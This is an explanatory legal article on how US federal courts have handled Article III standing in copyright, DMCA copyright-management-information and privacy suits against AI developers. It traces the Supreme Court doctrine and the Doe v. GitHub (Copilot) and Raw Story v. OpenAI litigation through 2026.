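# Standing to sue AI developers in US copyright, DMCA and privacy cases since 2022

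## What must a plaintiff show before a federal court will hear a suit against an AI developer?

Standing is the rule that only a person with a personal stake in a dispute may bring it to court. In federal court, the rule comes from Article III of the Constitution, which limits judges to "Cases" and "Controversies", so lawyers call it Article III standing. A plaintiff has standing if the defendant has caused the plaintiff an injury, or is about to, and the court can provide a remedy. A federal judge who finds no standing may not decide whether the defendant broke the law.

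Generative AI systems produce text, pictures or computer code after training on huge collections of existing material. Since 2022, people whose material is in those collections have sued the developers, who have often answered that these plaintiffs suffered no injury. The defendants in Doe v. GitHub made that argument against programmers, and OpenAI made it against two news publishers in Raw Story v. OpenAI. An appeals court revived the Raw Story suit on 4 December 2026, according to *US Appeals Court Reopens News Outlets' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI* (Patton, 2026). Developers have also made the argument against internet users who object to the use of their personal data. The main rules come from three Supreme Court cases unrelated to AI, which concerned endangered animals, a people-search website and a credit bureau.

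### Injury, causation and remedy

In the Supreme Court's *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), conservation groups challenged a rule that freed federal agencies from consulting about endangered species when they paid for projects abroad. Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion contains the list of elements that judges still use:

- The plaintiff has suffered an "injury in fact". The injury must be concrete, it must affect the plaintiff personally, and it must be actual or imminent rather than hypothetical.
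- The injury is traceable to the defendant's conduct, and not to the independent act of some third party who is not before the court.
- A favourable decision is likely to remedy the injury.

The groups lost on the first element. Two of their members had travelled to Egypt and Sri Lanka and hoped to return to see crocodiles, elephants and leopards, but neither had plans to do so. One of them, asked when she would go back, said only that it would not be next year. Scalia wrote that "some day" intentions do not make an injury imminent. He and three colleagues also thought the groups failed on the third element. The agencies that funded the projects were not defendants, and American money covered only a fraction of the cost, so a court order might not have helped the animals.

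Causation has had less attention than injury in the AI cases, but it could matter. For example, if an aggregator reposts a news article without the reporter's name and an AI developer copies that version, the developer can argue that someone else removed the name.

The plaintiff must establish all three elements of standing, and the burden grows as the case proceeds. On a motion to dismiss, before either side has gathered evidence, general factual allegations can be enough if they plausibly describe an injury. On a motion for summary judgment, when a judge considers whether the case needs a trial, the plaintiff needs sworn statements or other evidence of specific facts. At trial, the plaintiff has to prove those facts. The judges in Doe v. GitHub and Raw Story ruled on standing at the motion-to-dismiss stage.

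### When a broken statute is also an injury

Congress often gives people a right to sue, and a fixed sum in damages, when a company breaks a particular rule. In *Spokeo, Inc. v. Robins* (2016), the Supreme Court had to decide whether breaking the rule is itself the injury. Spokeo ran a website that compiled profiles of people from many databases. Its profile of Thomas Robins described a fairly affluent married man in his fifties, with children, a job and a graduate degree. Robins said all of this was wrong. He sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law that requires consumer reporting companies to follow reasonable procedures to keep their reports accurate. A company that wilfully fails to do so can owe the consumer $100 to $1,000 per violation.

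The appeals court had let Robins proceed because Spokeo had allegedly violated his own statutory rights and not just other people's. The Supreme Court held that this showed the injury was personal to Robins, but not that it was concrete, meaning that it actually existed. A plaintiff cannot rely on "a bare procedural violation, divorced from any concrete harm". Justice Samuel Alito gave the example of a company that publishes a wrong zip code, which may violate the statute, though it is hard to see how it would hurt anyone. The justices sent the case back without deciding whether Robins's own injury was concrete.

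A concrete injury need not be physical or financial. For intangible harms, Alito pointed judges to history and the judgment of Congress. In the historical inquiry, now usually called the search for a historical analogue, the judge asks whether the harm bears a close relationship to one that English or American courts have traditionally accepted as grounds for a lawsuit. This proved hard to apply. The Congressional Research Service's *Privacy Law and Private Rights of Action* (2021) gives the example of shops that printed too much of a customer's card number on a receipt. One federal appeals court found no concrete harm when a receipt showed ten digits, and another found concrete harm when it showed sixteen.

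TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021) made the test stricter. TransUnion, a credit bureau, sold reports with an alert for anyone whose first and last name matched a name on a Treasury Department list that includes suspected terrorists and drug traffickers. A car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez after seeing such an alert. He sued under the same 1970 act for himself and a class of people who had received mailings about similar alerts, 8,185 in all. TransUnion had sent reports containing the alert to prospective creditors for 1,853 of them. It did not send the files of the other 6,332 to anyone during the period at issue, according to SCOTUSblog, a site that covers the Court.

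Both lower courts had found standing for the whole class. The Supreme Court, by five votes to four, found it only for the 1,853 people whose reports had reached a creditor. Their injury was close enough to defamation, the old wrong of damaging someone's reputation by telling a falsehood to a third party. The others had no such injury because, as Shams explains in a law journal article on the decision, nobody had yet shared the false information about them. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, compared their files to an insulting letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer. Fewer than a quarter of the class could therefore recover damages for inaccurate files, although TransUnion had treated all 8,185 members with the same carelessness.

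TransUnion drew heavy criticism. Chemerinsky (2021) wrote in *What's Standing After TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* that the Court had accepted for decades that Congress may create a right and that violating it is injury enough. He argued that if judges took the demand for a close analogue seriously, countless federal laws would become unenforceable in federal court, including the Freedom of Information Act and the ban on child labour. Justice Clarence Thomas, who wrote the main dissent, had set out a narrower alternative in his separate opinion in Spokeo. He wrote that courts have always required proof of special harm from people who sue over duties owed to the public, but not from people who sue over their own private rights. A landowner, for example, can sue a neighbour who steps on the land without proving any further harm.

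The disagreement is partly about what standing is for. In Lujan, Scalia worried that Congress would give private citizens the president's job of seeing that the laws are obeyed. Thomas replied that this concern hardly arises when one private party sues another over a duty owed to the plaintiff personally. Most plaintiffs suing AI developers would describe their suits that way, but Thomas's view lost by one vote, and lower courts have to apply the majority's.

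### Damages, injunctions and separate claims

The 6,332 class members also argued that, even if nobody had seen the alerts in their files, TransUnion might have sent those alerts out at any time, and that this risk was itself a harm. *Spokeo* gave them some support, since Alito had written that a risk of real harm can sometimes be concrete. The Court answered that they had confused injunctions with damages. An injunction is a court order about future conduct, so a person facing an imminent and substantial risk may ask for one before the harm occurs, whereas damages compensate for something that has already happened. Alston & Bird's *Supreme Court Hardens Concrete Injury* (2021) briefly describes this part of the ruling.

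In *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, Justice Kavanaugh gave the example of a woman who drives home a little way ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely. She was in danger but has no injury to sue over. She could sue if the driver had hit her, or perhaps if knowing about the danger had caused a separate harm such as emotional distress, though the Court took no position on that. The claims of the 6,332 class members also failed because they had not shown a sufficient likelihood that anyone would ask for their files or that TransUnion would release them, as Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Limits Article III Standing for Class Action Plaintiffs* notes.

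Under Lujan, past exposure to unlawful conduct does not by itself give a plaintiff standing to seek an injunction. A writer who found a passage of her work in a chatbot's answer last year might have standing to seek damages from the developer but not an injunction, unless the chatbot was likely to reproduce her work again.

Judges test standing separately for each claim and each form of relief. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That Article III Requires All Class Members To Prove* treats this as central to TransUnion. In that case, 1,853 class members had standing for one claim but not for their claims that TransUnion's mailings to them were defective. Only Ramirez, the named plaintiff, could seek damages on those claims. The trial judge in Raw Story also ruled separately on standing for damages and for an injunction, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Raw Story Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* (2024).

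A defendant can seek early dismissal by arguing that the plaintiff lacks standing or that the complaint fails to state a claim, meaning that the defendant would not have broken the law even if every fact alleged were true. News reports often confuse the two. Under the federal rules of procedure, a dismissal for failure to state a claim normally counts as a decision on the merits, so it ends the claim, apart from an appeal, unless the judge grants leave to amend (permission to file a corrected complaint). A dismissal for lack of standing does not decide whether the defendant's conduct was lawful. It is ordinarily "without prejudice", so the plaintiff may sue again with better facts. GZERO Media's *OpenAI scores a copyright win in court* (2024) reported the first Raw Story dismissal in those terms.

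A plaintiff who lacks standing in federal court might still be able to sue in state court, because Article III binds only federal courts. Justice Thomas pointed this out in a footnote to his TransUnion dissent. State court is a real option for a privacy claim under state law, but it is little use to most of the publishers and programmers, because the statute they rely on directs injured people to a federal district court.

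### Section 1202 of the DMCA

That statute is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA). The relevant part, section 1202(b), protects copyright management information (CMI), which is information conveyed with a work. The U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights § 1202* defines CMI to include the work's title, the names of its author and copyright owner, the copyright notice, and the terms and conditions for using the work. Those terms matter to programmers, who often publish code free of charge on condition that anyone who reuses it keeps the licence and the author's name attached.

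Plaintiffs in the AI cases rely mainly on two paragraphs of section 1202 of the DMCA. Paragraph (b)(1) forbids intentionally removing or altering copyright management information (CMI) without authority. Paragraph (b)(3) forbids distributing works, or copies of works, knowing that CMI has been removed or altered without authority. Under either paragraph, the defendant must also have known, or in a civil case had reasonable grounds to know, that the act would "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" copyright infringement. Lawyers call this the double knowledge requirement. An engineer who strips the author's name from millions of web pages to save space has removed CMI intentionally, but may have had no reason to know that this would help or hide an infringement. The requirement concerns whether the defendant broke the law, so a plaintiff can have standing and still lose on it.

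The companion provision, 17 U.S.C. § 1203, allows "any person injured" by a violation to sue. The court may grant an injunction, and the plaintiff may claim either actual losses together with the violator's profits, or statutory damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation without proving any loss. If a court counted each article as one violation, a publisher with 10,000 articles in a training set could ask for at least $25 million. Neither the word "injured" nor the availability of statutory damages is enough to give the publisher Article III standing, since the 1970 Fair Credit Reporting Act, at issue in *Spokeo* and *TransUnion*, also provided statutory damages.

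Section 1203 also does not require the plaintiff to register the copyright. The Copyright Act requires registration before an ordinary infringement suit over an American work, and it generally rules out statutory damages if the infringement began before the owner registered. These rules are a serious obstacle for anyone who publishes quickly and in quantity. Raw Story (2026) says it publishes 40 to 60 articles a day. Its suit against OpenAI claimed only the removal of CMI, not infringement, as Patently-O's *Raw Story v. OpenAI* (2024) observed.

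Copyright owners who have registered their works and sue for infringement seldom face a challenge to their standing. Courts have long accepted unauthorised copying as grounds for a suit, so these plaintiffs need not find a historical analogue for their injury. In Spokeo, Justice Thomas listed infringement of intellectual property alongside trespass among the wrongs that traditionally had a remedy without proof of further damage. Unlike a defamatory letter, which harms nobody's reputation while it sits in a drawer, an unauthorised copy of a novel can infringe the author's right of reproduction even if nobody else sees it. Developers have therefore focused on the merits, especially the defence of fair use.

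Judges have differed on what injury gives a plaintiff standing under section 1202 of the DMCA. In The Intercept v. OpenAI, Judge Jed Rakoff found "the same kind of property-based harms traditionally actionable in copyright" (quoted in Loeb & Loeb's *Intercept Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc*, 2025). Other judges have asked whether anyone saw the work without its author's name.

### The input theory and the output theory

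How much that matters depends on when the violation allegedly happened. Suppose a developer's software downloads a news article, removes the reporter's byline and saves the rest as training data. Under the input theory, the developer has already violated paragraph (b)(1), whatever the finished model later produces. If the chatbot gives a user several of the article's paragraphs word for word a year later without naming the reporter, that reply is the violation under the output theory. It usually falls under paragraph (b)(3), because the developer has distributed a copy of the work without its CMI.

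Each theory raises a different standing problem. Under the input theory, the plaintiff can point to something that has already happened, but the stripped copy may never have left the developer's computers, and the developer will compare it to the 6,332 credit files that TransUnion never sent to a third party. The output theory involves a third party who receives the model's output, but the plaintiff must show that the model has reproduced the plaintiff's own article, out of the enormous number it was trained on, or, to get an injunction, that there is a substantial risk that it will.

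## Can programmers sue because an AI coding tool might repeat their code without credit?

The programmers in Doe v. GitHub relied on the output theory, but at first they had no example of the tool repeating their own code. GitHub, which Microsoft bought in 2018, is the largest host of open-source software, whose authors publish the source code for others to use. A programmer who starts a project there can choose from thirteen suggested licences. Eleven of them require every copy to carry the author's name, the copyright notice and the licence terms.

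In June 2021, GitHub and OpenAI released Copilot, a subscription tool that suggests code while a programmer types. It runs on a version of Codex, an OpenAI model trained on billions of lines of public code, including code on GitHub. The programmers sued both companies and Microsoft in a federal court in California in late 2022, alleging that Copilot sometimes reproduced licensed code without the author's name or the licence. They sought to represent everyone in the United States who had stored code under one of GitHub's suggested licences in a public GitHub repository (a project's online folder) since January 2015. They used pseudonyms such as J. Doe 1 because, they said, their lawyers had received death threats over the case.

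### An injunction but no damages

Judge Jon Tigar of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California first ruled on standing in his May 2023 *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss*. The programmers had alleged injuries to their privacy and to their rights in the code. They claimed that the companies had built their "sensitive personal data" into Copilot and exposed it to third parties, but they never identified the data. Tigar could not infer that any of it was private, so he found no injury to their privacy. He dismissed, with leave to amend, the claims for breach of GitHub's privacy policy and terms of service, violation of California's consumer privacy law, and negligence. The programmers left the claims under the privacy policy and the privacy law out of their next complaint.

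The claims about code went further. The complaint gave several examples of Copilot's output matching licensed code published on GitHub, but none of that code belonged to the plaintiffs. In a class action, the named plaintiffs must have been injured themselves. Tigar held that these programmers could not seek damages because their complaint showed copying only of other people's code.

The programmers also sought damages because Copilot might reproduce their code at any time. With so many people using it, they said, this was a "virtual certainty" for any particular plaintiff. Tigar agreed that the risk was personal to them, since the code was their own. But under *TransUnion*, plaintiffs cannot get damages for risk alone, and the programmers had not described any separate harm that the risk was already causing.

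The same risk was enough to let the programmers seek an injunction. Tigar found a "realistic danger" that the tools would reproduce their code. He relied on allegations that the companies had trained the tools on all public GitHub repositories, that the tools had reproduced well-known code in response to related prompts, and that GitHub's internal research showed that Copilot reproduced code from its training data "about 1% of the time". The programmers also alleged that the companies had changed Copilot so that it no longer reproduced licence text, names and copyright notices, so any of their code that it reproduced would probably appear without credit.

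The 1% figure does not give the odds that Copilot will repeat one programmer's code, because it covers matches with any of the billions of lines in the training data. If Copilot made ten million suggestions in a day, about 100,000 would match something, but most of those might be the same few popular functions. The companies made a similar objection, saying the programmers should have explained what their code did, how often it appeared on GitHub and how likely a user was to type a prompt that would produce it. Tigar replied that this was too much to ask at the pleading stage, because only the companies knew how the tools worked.

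In a footnote, Tigar added that the programmers suggested in their briefs that training on their code was itself an injury. Their complaint did not describe that injury, so he did not decide whether it would give them standing. This difference between the briefs and the complaint mattered again on appeal.

### The programmers test Copilot themselves

The programmers then typed parts of their own code into Copilot to see what it would suggest. Their amended complaint, which added a fifth plaintiff, described the results for three of them:

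- Copilot suggested code that, according to the complaint, appeared in no source file on GitHub except Doe 1's.
- Given the first few lines of Doe 2's code, Copilot completed it with only "cosmetic" differences in wording.
- Copilot offered near-verbatim or verbatim continuations of two pieces of code by Doe 5, one of them a software test.

In January 2024, Tigar held that these examples gave Does 1, 2 and 5 standing to seek damages (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting in Part Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). Does 3 and 4 still had no example of their own code in Copilot's output, so Tigar dismissed their request for damages with prejudice, meaning they could not try again. They could still seek an injunction.

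The companies argued that the three successful plaintiffs had manufactured their injury by prompting the tool themselves. They relied on Clapper v. Amnesty International (2013), in which the Supreme Court held that people who feared government surveillance could not create standing by spending money to avoid it. Tigar distinguished Clapper because its plaintiffs had spent money to avoid a harm that might never happen, whereas Copilot had already produced the programmers' code without their names. He also cited a 1982 Supreme Court decision that allowed a "tester" to sue over housing discrimination. Testers pose as people looking for a home to find out whether a landlord or agent will lie to them. The defendant still inflicts the injury, even though the tester sought it out.

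The companies also argued that no ordinary user would type the prompts the programmers had used, and that perhaps nobody would want to copy this code. "Maybe so", Tigar wrote, but Article III does not require a plaintiff to show otherwise. He treated the amount of damages as a separate matter, so a programmer whose code has appeared only on his own screen may have standing but recover very little. Tigar read the injury requirement generously. In TransUnion, the class members whose files stayed inside the company recovered nothing, and a sceptical judge could say that code shown only to its own author has not reached a third party either. Tigar did not discuss that comparison.

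A plaintiff normally needs standing on the day the suit begins, and the companies' last objection was that the programmers had not shown that Copilot produced these examples before then. Tigar answered that an amended complaint replaces the original, and that the programmers had run their tests before filing the amended one.

### Why the copyright information claim failed

The evidence that gave the programmers standing to seek damages also weakened their claim under section 1202(b). Tigar had allowed that claim to proceed in 2023. But in their amended complaint, the programmers said that Copilot's output was often a verbatim copy but "even more often it is a modification", such as a near-identical version or different code that carried out the same algorithm. They also acknowledged that the examples from Does 1, 2 and 5 all contained some variation. Tigar agreed with the companies that section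 1202(b) applies only when someone removes CMI from an identical copy of a work, a rule known as the identicality requirement. He dismissed the claim in the same January order, with leave to amend.

The programmers tried again with two new allegations. First, they pointed to an optional filter that compares Copilot's suggestions, together with about 150 characters of surrounding code, against public code on GitHub and blocks any match. They argued that GitHub would hardly need this filter if Copilot did not copy code verbatim. Second, they cited research by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who found that language models memorise more of their training data when the models are larger, passages are repeated more often in the data, and prompts are longer.

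Tigar found neither allegation sufficient and dismissed the section 1202(b) claim on 24 June 2024, this time with prejudice. In the *Order Granting in Part Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (2024) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he wrote that the existence of a filter did not make Copilot more likely to output an identical copy of the plaintiffs' works. The Carlini study had not examined their code, and it had found that Copilot "rarely emits memorized code in benign situations". Most memorised output came after long prompts that closely resembled the training data. The programmers had tried prompts taken from their own files and still had no identical copy.

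The June dismissal was for failure to state a claim, and Tigar did not withdraw his findings on standing. He had found a realistic danger that Copilot would reproduce the plaintiffs' code, and then found it implausible that Copilot would produce an identical copy. These findings may be consistent, because a slightly altered copy without the author's name might injure a programmer, and might break an open-source licence, without meeting the identical-copy test he had adopted for section 1202(b).

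Trial courts disagreed about that test. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Certify Order for Interlocutory Appeal* (2024) notes that a federal court in Texas had found no identical-copy rule in the wording of the statute, and one in Nevada had warned that such a rule would weaken the protection Congress intended. Several courts in California had adopted the rule. As far as Tigar knew, no appeals court had ruled on it. In September 2024, he allowed the programmers to ask for an immediate appeal, which federal courts permit only in exceptional cases before a suit has ended. He paused the rest of the case, and the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, accepted the appeal on 19 December 2024, as Mealey's reported in *9th Circuit Accepts Appeal In GitHub DMCA AI Case* (2025).

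### The standing arguments on appeal

Tigar had sent the Ninth Circuit only the question of identicality. But a federal court can't decide a claim unless the plaintiff has standing, so the companies could raise their objections to standing again.

Microsoft and OpenAI told the appeals court that the programmers had alleged "only hypothetical injuries", according to Weld's summary in *Microsoft, OpenAI Ask 9th Circ. To Toss Coders' DMCA Claims* (2025). At the hearing in February 2026, GitHub's lawyer, Chris Cariello, told the judges that the programmers had never suffered the injury they were suing over and never would, according to Courthouse News. He also objected, as the companies had in 2023, that the programmers had not alleged what their code did or how often it might appear. The programmers replied that removing their copyright management information was a concrete injury that had already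 occurred.

The companies also argued that testing had found no matches in ordinary use, and that the near-verbatim examples showed only what Copilot did when a file's author fed part of the file back into it. The programmers answered that they had concrete evidence of a substantial risk, not speculation. Their complaint contained the three plaintiffs' examples and alleged that the chance of identical output was "only increasing as the model scales".

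The companies responded separately to the claim that they had removed CMI during training. They argued that the programmers lacked standing to bring it and that it was moot anyway, meaning a court could no longer provide a useful remedy. The programmers replied that a court could still remedy the injury.

### Standing, but no claim

The three Ninth Circuit judges held on 16 September 2026 that the programmers had standing for their DMCA claim because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury, according to the summary that court staff attached to the opinion by Miller (2026), *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*. Tigar allowed the request for an injunction in 2023 for the same reason. The summary does not mention the output that Does 1, 2 and 5 had generated themselves, so it is little help to other plaintiffs who argue that testing a model on their own work supports a claim for damages.

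The programmers then lost on the merits. Miller accepted that the complaint contained examples of "essentially verbatim" copies. But section 1202(b) forbids removing or altering CMI, and the programmers themselves said that Copilot generates code by predicting the most likely continuation of a prompt. Miller concluded that Copilot creates new works that never contained their CMI, so there was nothing to remove. Cariello had made a similar argument at the hearing, saying that "stripping is an act".

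Tigar had compared the output with the original to see whether they were identical, while the Ninth Circuit asked whether anyone had removed CMI from an existing copy. The court wrote that "merely alleging that a similar or derivative work does not include the CMI" is not enough without facts that show its removal, as quoted in *Doe v. Github* (2026), an article by CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting the companies. CCIA acknowledges that the ruling does not protect all AI-generated code and that a close resemblance can still be circumstantial evidence of removal. A future plaintiff might combine verbatim output with evidence of how the developer processed the original files.

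The programmers in this case could not make that argument through the input theory because the judges held that they had forfeited that theory by not raising it properly in time. They had not given the court enough notice that they wanted to pursue it, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*. The Ninth Circuit therefore did not decide whether a developer violates section 1202(b) by deleting names and licences from code before training. The publishers in Raw Story did sue over the removal of CMI from training material.

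The Authors Guild and three publishers' associations had supported the plaintiffs, according to the list of briefs in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Doe 1 v. Github*. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the decision "a big win" for internet users and programmers. Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, wrote for the group that the plaintiffs had tried to turn a narrow provision into a new source of copyright liability. Programmers routinely reuse and adapt one another's code, so a broad reading of section 1202(b) could have exposed them to claims, as well as technology companies.

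### What standing gained the programmers

Because the Ninth Circuit found that the programmers had standing, it decided their main claim, and it ruled against them. If the court had accepted the companies' argument about injury, it would not have reached the meaning of section 1202(b), and the programmers could ordinarily have sued again with better evidence. Instead, their claim was dismissed with prejudice, and trial courts throughout the circuit must follow the published opinion. Other plaintiffs may benefit more from the standing ruling, since they can now cite an appeals court decision that accepted the risk of future output as an injury.

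Two claims for breach of contract remain. The first is against GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI for reproducing code without the credit and notices that the open-source licences require. The second is against GitHub alone for selling licensed material. In June 2024, Judge Tigar refused to dismiss the licence claim against OpenAI, which had argued that Copilot was GitHub's product. He noted the allegations that Copilot needs OpenAI's Codex to function and that the companies built Copilot in partnership.

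The licence claim does not require the programmers to prove that anyone removed CMI, which was the problem that defeated the DMCA claim. They allege that the licences require credit on any copy or derivative work, which could include a near-verbatim suggestion. But they cannot claim the DMCA's statutory damages for breach of contract, and it may be hard to put a dollar value on missing credit for code they gave away.

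The contract claims also arise under state law, and Tigar had based his jurisdiction over the state claims on their connection to the federal one. A federal judge who has dismissed every federal claim may decline to keep the remaining state claims, unless there is another basis for jurisdiction. The programmers might then have to continue in state court, where Article III would not apply.

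## Is a publisher injured when author names and copyright notices are stripped from training data?

Raw Story Media and AlterNet Media sued OpenAI in New York in February 2024 on the input theory, which the Ninth Circuit later declined to consider in the GitHub case. The two publishers, which had put more than 400,000 news articles and columns online, alleged that OpenAI removed the author, title and copyright information from thousands of them before using them to train ChatGPT. The Intercept, a news site with the same lawyers, filed a nearly identical complaint on the same day. Judges have disagreed about whether these publishers suffered an injury and, if so, when.

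### From web page to chatbot

Raw Story and AlterNet alleged that their articles were in three of OpenAI's training sets, WebText, WebText2 and Common Crawl. Such sets range from collections of pages linked on Reddit to "a scrape of most of the internet".

A web page also contains menus and advertisements, so the developer runs a program to extract the main text. The Intercept identified two that OpenAI had used, Dragnet and Newspaper. Dragnet cannot extract the author or title. Newspaper can, but The Intercept alleged that OpenAI left them out so that the results would match Dragnet's, according to the court's opinion on FindLaw. It also alleged that OpenAI had used the same or similar tools for every model since GPT-2, released in 2019.

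| Step | What allegedly happens to the article | What judges have found |
|---|---|---|
| Download | OpenAI copies the web page | The publishers did not base their claim on this step |
| Extraction | A program copies the text without the author, title or copyright notice | Injury: Rakoff, Stein and Chhabria, because the harm resembles infringement; Wesley, because extraction makes an unauthorised copy. No injury: McMahon and Jacobs |
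| Storage | The stripped copy stays in the training set | No injury: McMahon |
| Training | The model learns from the stripped text | McMahon: the publishers' real grievance, but section 1202 does not cover it |
| Output | ChatGPT gives a user the text without credit | McMahon: possibly an injury, but the risk is too remote |

### Judge McMahon's dismissal

Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed the Raw Story suit on 7 November 2024. According to Sookman's *Copyright management information insights from Raw Story v OpenAI* (2024), no court had previously dismissed a CMI claim for lack of standing.

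The publishers argued that removing CMI, like infringing copyright, interferes with the owner's right to decide how later versions of a work may differ from the published one. McMahon (2024), in *Decision and Order*, replied that section 1202 gives owners no such right, since OpenAI could copy or even adapt the articles without violating that section as long as it kept the CMI intact. She also cited a congressional report that described the law's purpose as "preventing fraud and misinformation" in the electronic marketplace and meeting treaty obligations, and concluded that Congress had not meant to guard against injuries to property.

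If the law is meant to prevent deception, a stripped copy that nobody outside the company sees has not yet deceived anyone. McMahon found no historical analogue for removing copyright management information (CMI) without sharing the stripped work with anyone else. The publishers had not described any "actual adverse effects", and she compared their position to Justice Thomas's dissent in *TransUnion*. She therefore held that they could not seek damages.

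The publishers also asked for an injunction ordering OpenAI to delete the stripped articles from its training sets, citing the risk that ChatGPT would reproduce an article without credit. OpenAI conceded that this would resemble several traditional wrongs, including "reverse passing off", in which a seller presents another person's work as its own. It disputed only whether the risk was substantial. McMahon agreed with OpenAI that, given the amount of material in the training sets, the chance of ChatGPT plagiarising one of these publishers' articles "seems remote". The publishers had statistics on plagiarism by an earlier version of ChatGPT, but McMahon wanted facts about the current one.

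In the GitHub case, Judge Tigar had accepted a general figure for Copilot's output. Judge McMahon instead asked about the risk to these publishers' own articles. That risk is very hard to estimate without access to OpenAI's records.

McMahon also thought the publishers' real complaint was that OpenAI had used their articles without paying. They had objected that it was paying other news organisations for licences. She held that unpaid training was not the kind of harm that section 1202 addresses, but left open whether it was an injury and whether another law might cover it.

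### A second complaint with the same result

McMahon refused leave to amend for the time being but allowed the publishers to ask again with a draft complaint attached, which they did two weeks later. The draft described OpenAI's technical processes in more detail. The publishers now stressed that OpenAI had removed the CMI by means of infringement, because extraction involved copying the articles without permission. They also argued that OpenAI had unjustly enriched itself, relying on Packer v. Raging Capital, a 2024 Second Circuit decision that a plaintiff had standing to recover another party's improper profits without a separate financial loss.

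In the draft, the publishers admitted that they had tried to make ChatGPT reproduce one of their articles and failed. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Leave to Amend* (2024) quoted a line from TransUnion, that such a result "would ordinarily be cause for celebration, not a lawsuit". The publishers had examples of ChatGPT reproducing other organisations' articles, but OpenAI pointed out that the TransUnion class members whose files stayed inside the company could not rely on reports sent out about other people.

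That is a good argument against an injunction, though a failed test is weak evidence of what millions of users' prompts might produce. It does not answer the new argument about copying during extraction, which does not depend on ChatGPT's output. OpenAI responded that this was the same injury McMahon had already rejected. She agreed and refused leave to amend on 3 April 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *Raw Story Denied Opportunity to Amend OpenAI Copyright Suit* (2025) reported. She also rejected the comparison with unjust enrichment because the publishers had not explained how OpenAI's profits would have reached them or come from them. According to the publishers, she did not discuss *Packer*.

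### Two judges who found an injury

By then Judge Jed Rakoff, in the same courthouse, had allowed The Intercept's case to proceed. In his opinion of 20 February 2025, he treated CMI as one of an author's legal interests in an original work. Those interests "evolve over time", he wrote, so a right that Congress created in 1998 could still protect against an old kind of harm. Loeb & Loeb also quote him as saying that protecting CMI serves "the same incentives to create that justify traditional copyright". For example, a reporter's name on a story can bring her readers and future work, which are part of her incentive to write it.

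Rakoff did not require dissemination because he considered the removal of copyright management information similar enough to infringement, which does not require it either. McMahon had compared the removal to fraud, which requires that someone receive the false information. *Newsrooms vs. Neural Nets* (2025), a survey of these cases by the law firm Sterne Kessler, found that whether the DMCA claims survived had depended on how courts characterised the harm.

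But Rakoff's analogy has a weakness, because infringement interferes with an owner's control over copying, while section 1202 protects only the information attached to the work. The analogue need not be exact, so the disagreement is over how similar it must be.

The publishers and OpenAI also disagreed about whether the two rulings conflicted, and both changed their positions. In December 2024, OpenAI asked a panel of federal judges to move the copyright cases against it to one court. It said two judges had reached different results on "near-identical complaints brought by the same counsel". Raw Story and The Intercept opposed the transfer, arguing that extra allegations in The Intercept's amended complaint might explain the difference. But in January 2025, when Raw Story (2025) asked McMahon to accept its own amended complaint, its lawyers called the two complaints "largely identical", apart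 mainly from the unjust enrichment theory.

The panel sent the cases to Judge Sidney Stein on 3 April 2025, the day McMahon refused leave to amend. On 4 April, Stein held that The New York Times, the Daily News and several other newspapers, and the Center for Investigative Reporting (CIR), a non-profit news organisation, had standing for their DMCA claims (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025). He analysed concreteness and causation separately. Like Rakoff, he compared the harm to copyright infringement and did not require dissemination.

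Stein then held that the Daily News plaintiffs and CIR had stated a claim against OpenAI for removing CMI under section 1202(b)(1). The Times had not, so it lost that claim even though it had standing.

Raw Story and AlterNet were now the only publishers in the combined litigation whose CMI claims had failed for lack of standing. They asked Stein to reconsider, arguing in Raw Story's *Notice of Motion* (2025) that their proposed complaint matched CIR's on the removal claim and that OpenAI had obtained the transfer to avoid inconsistent rulings. They also argued that the case was ready to continue because OpenAI had already given them copies of their articles as they appeared in its training sets.

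In June 2025, Stein refused to reopen the final order, although he had disagreed with McMahon about the injury two months earlier. He held that the inconsistency between their rulings was not an "extraordinary circumstance" that justified doing so, as Loeb & Loeb's *In Re: OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) explains. His refusal did not endorse McMahon's view of the injury. The publishers appealed the next month.

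### The Second Circuit's answer

The publishers asked the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit to decide whether their injury had a close enough historical analogue. If it did not, they wanted access to OpenAI's records to find out whether OpenAI had disseminated their articles, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *In re OpenAI Inc Copyright Infringement Litigation Raw Story Media*.

At the hearing on 18 March 2026, the publishers said that OpenAI's text extractors had made new copies of the articles while removing the CMI (Zoppo, *OpenAI Goes Before Another Appeals Court to Fight Copyright Info Removal Allegations*). One judge asked OpenAI's lawyer about this and was surprised that he could not say whether the system had duplicated the articles, according to Keller (2026), *2nd Circ. Judge Unimpressed By OpenAI's IP Suit Stance*. *OpenAI faces skeptical Second Circuit panel in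 Raw Story Media appeal*, from ChatGPT Is Eating the World, reports that Judges Richard Wesley and Dennis Jacobs, who sat with Judge Eunice Lee, both asked him sceptical questions.

The court ruled 2–1 for the publishers on 4 December 2026, with Jacobs dissenting. Wesley wrote for the majority that the publishers had plausibly alleged an injury because removing the CMI involved making unauthorised copies (Faisal, 2026, *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI*). The majority therefore did not need to find an analogue for the loss of a byline. It left "for another day" whether removing CMI is an injury by itself.

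Wesley's reasoning is narrower than Rakoff's and Stein's, and the difference could matter in other cases. Suppose a publisher licenses its articles for training on condition that the developer keeps the authors' names, and the developer deletes them. Depending on the licence, the publisher might have trouble pointing to an unauthorised copy, but it has certainly lost its CMI. Rakoff's reasoning would cover that publisher more easily than Wesley's would.

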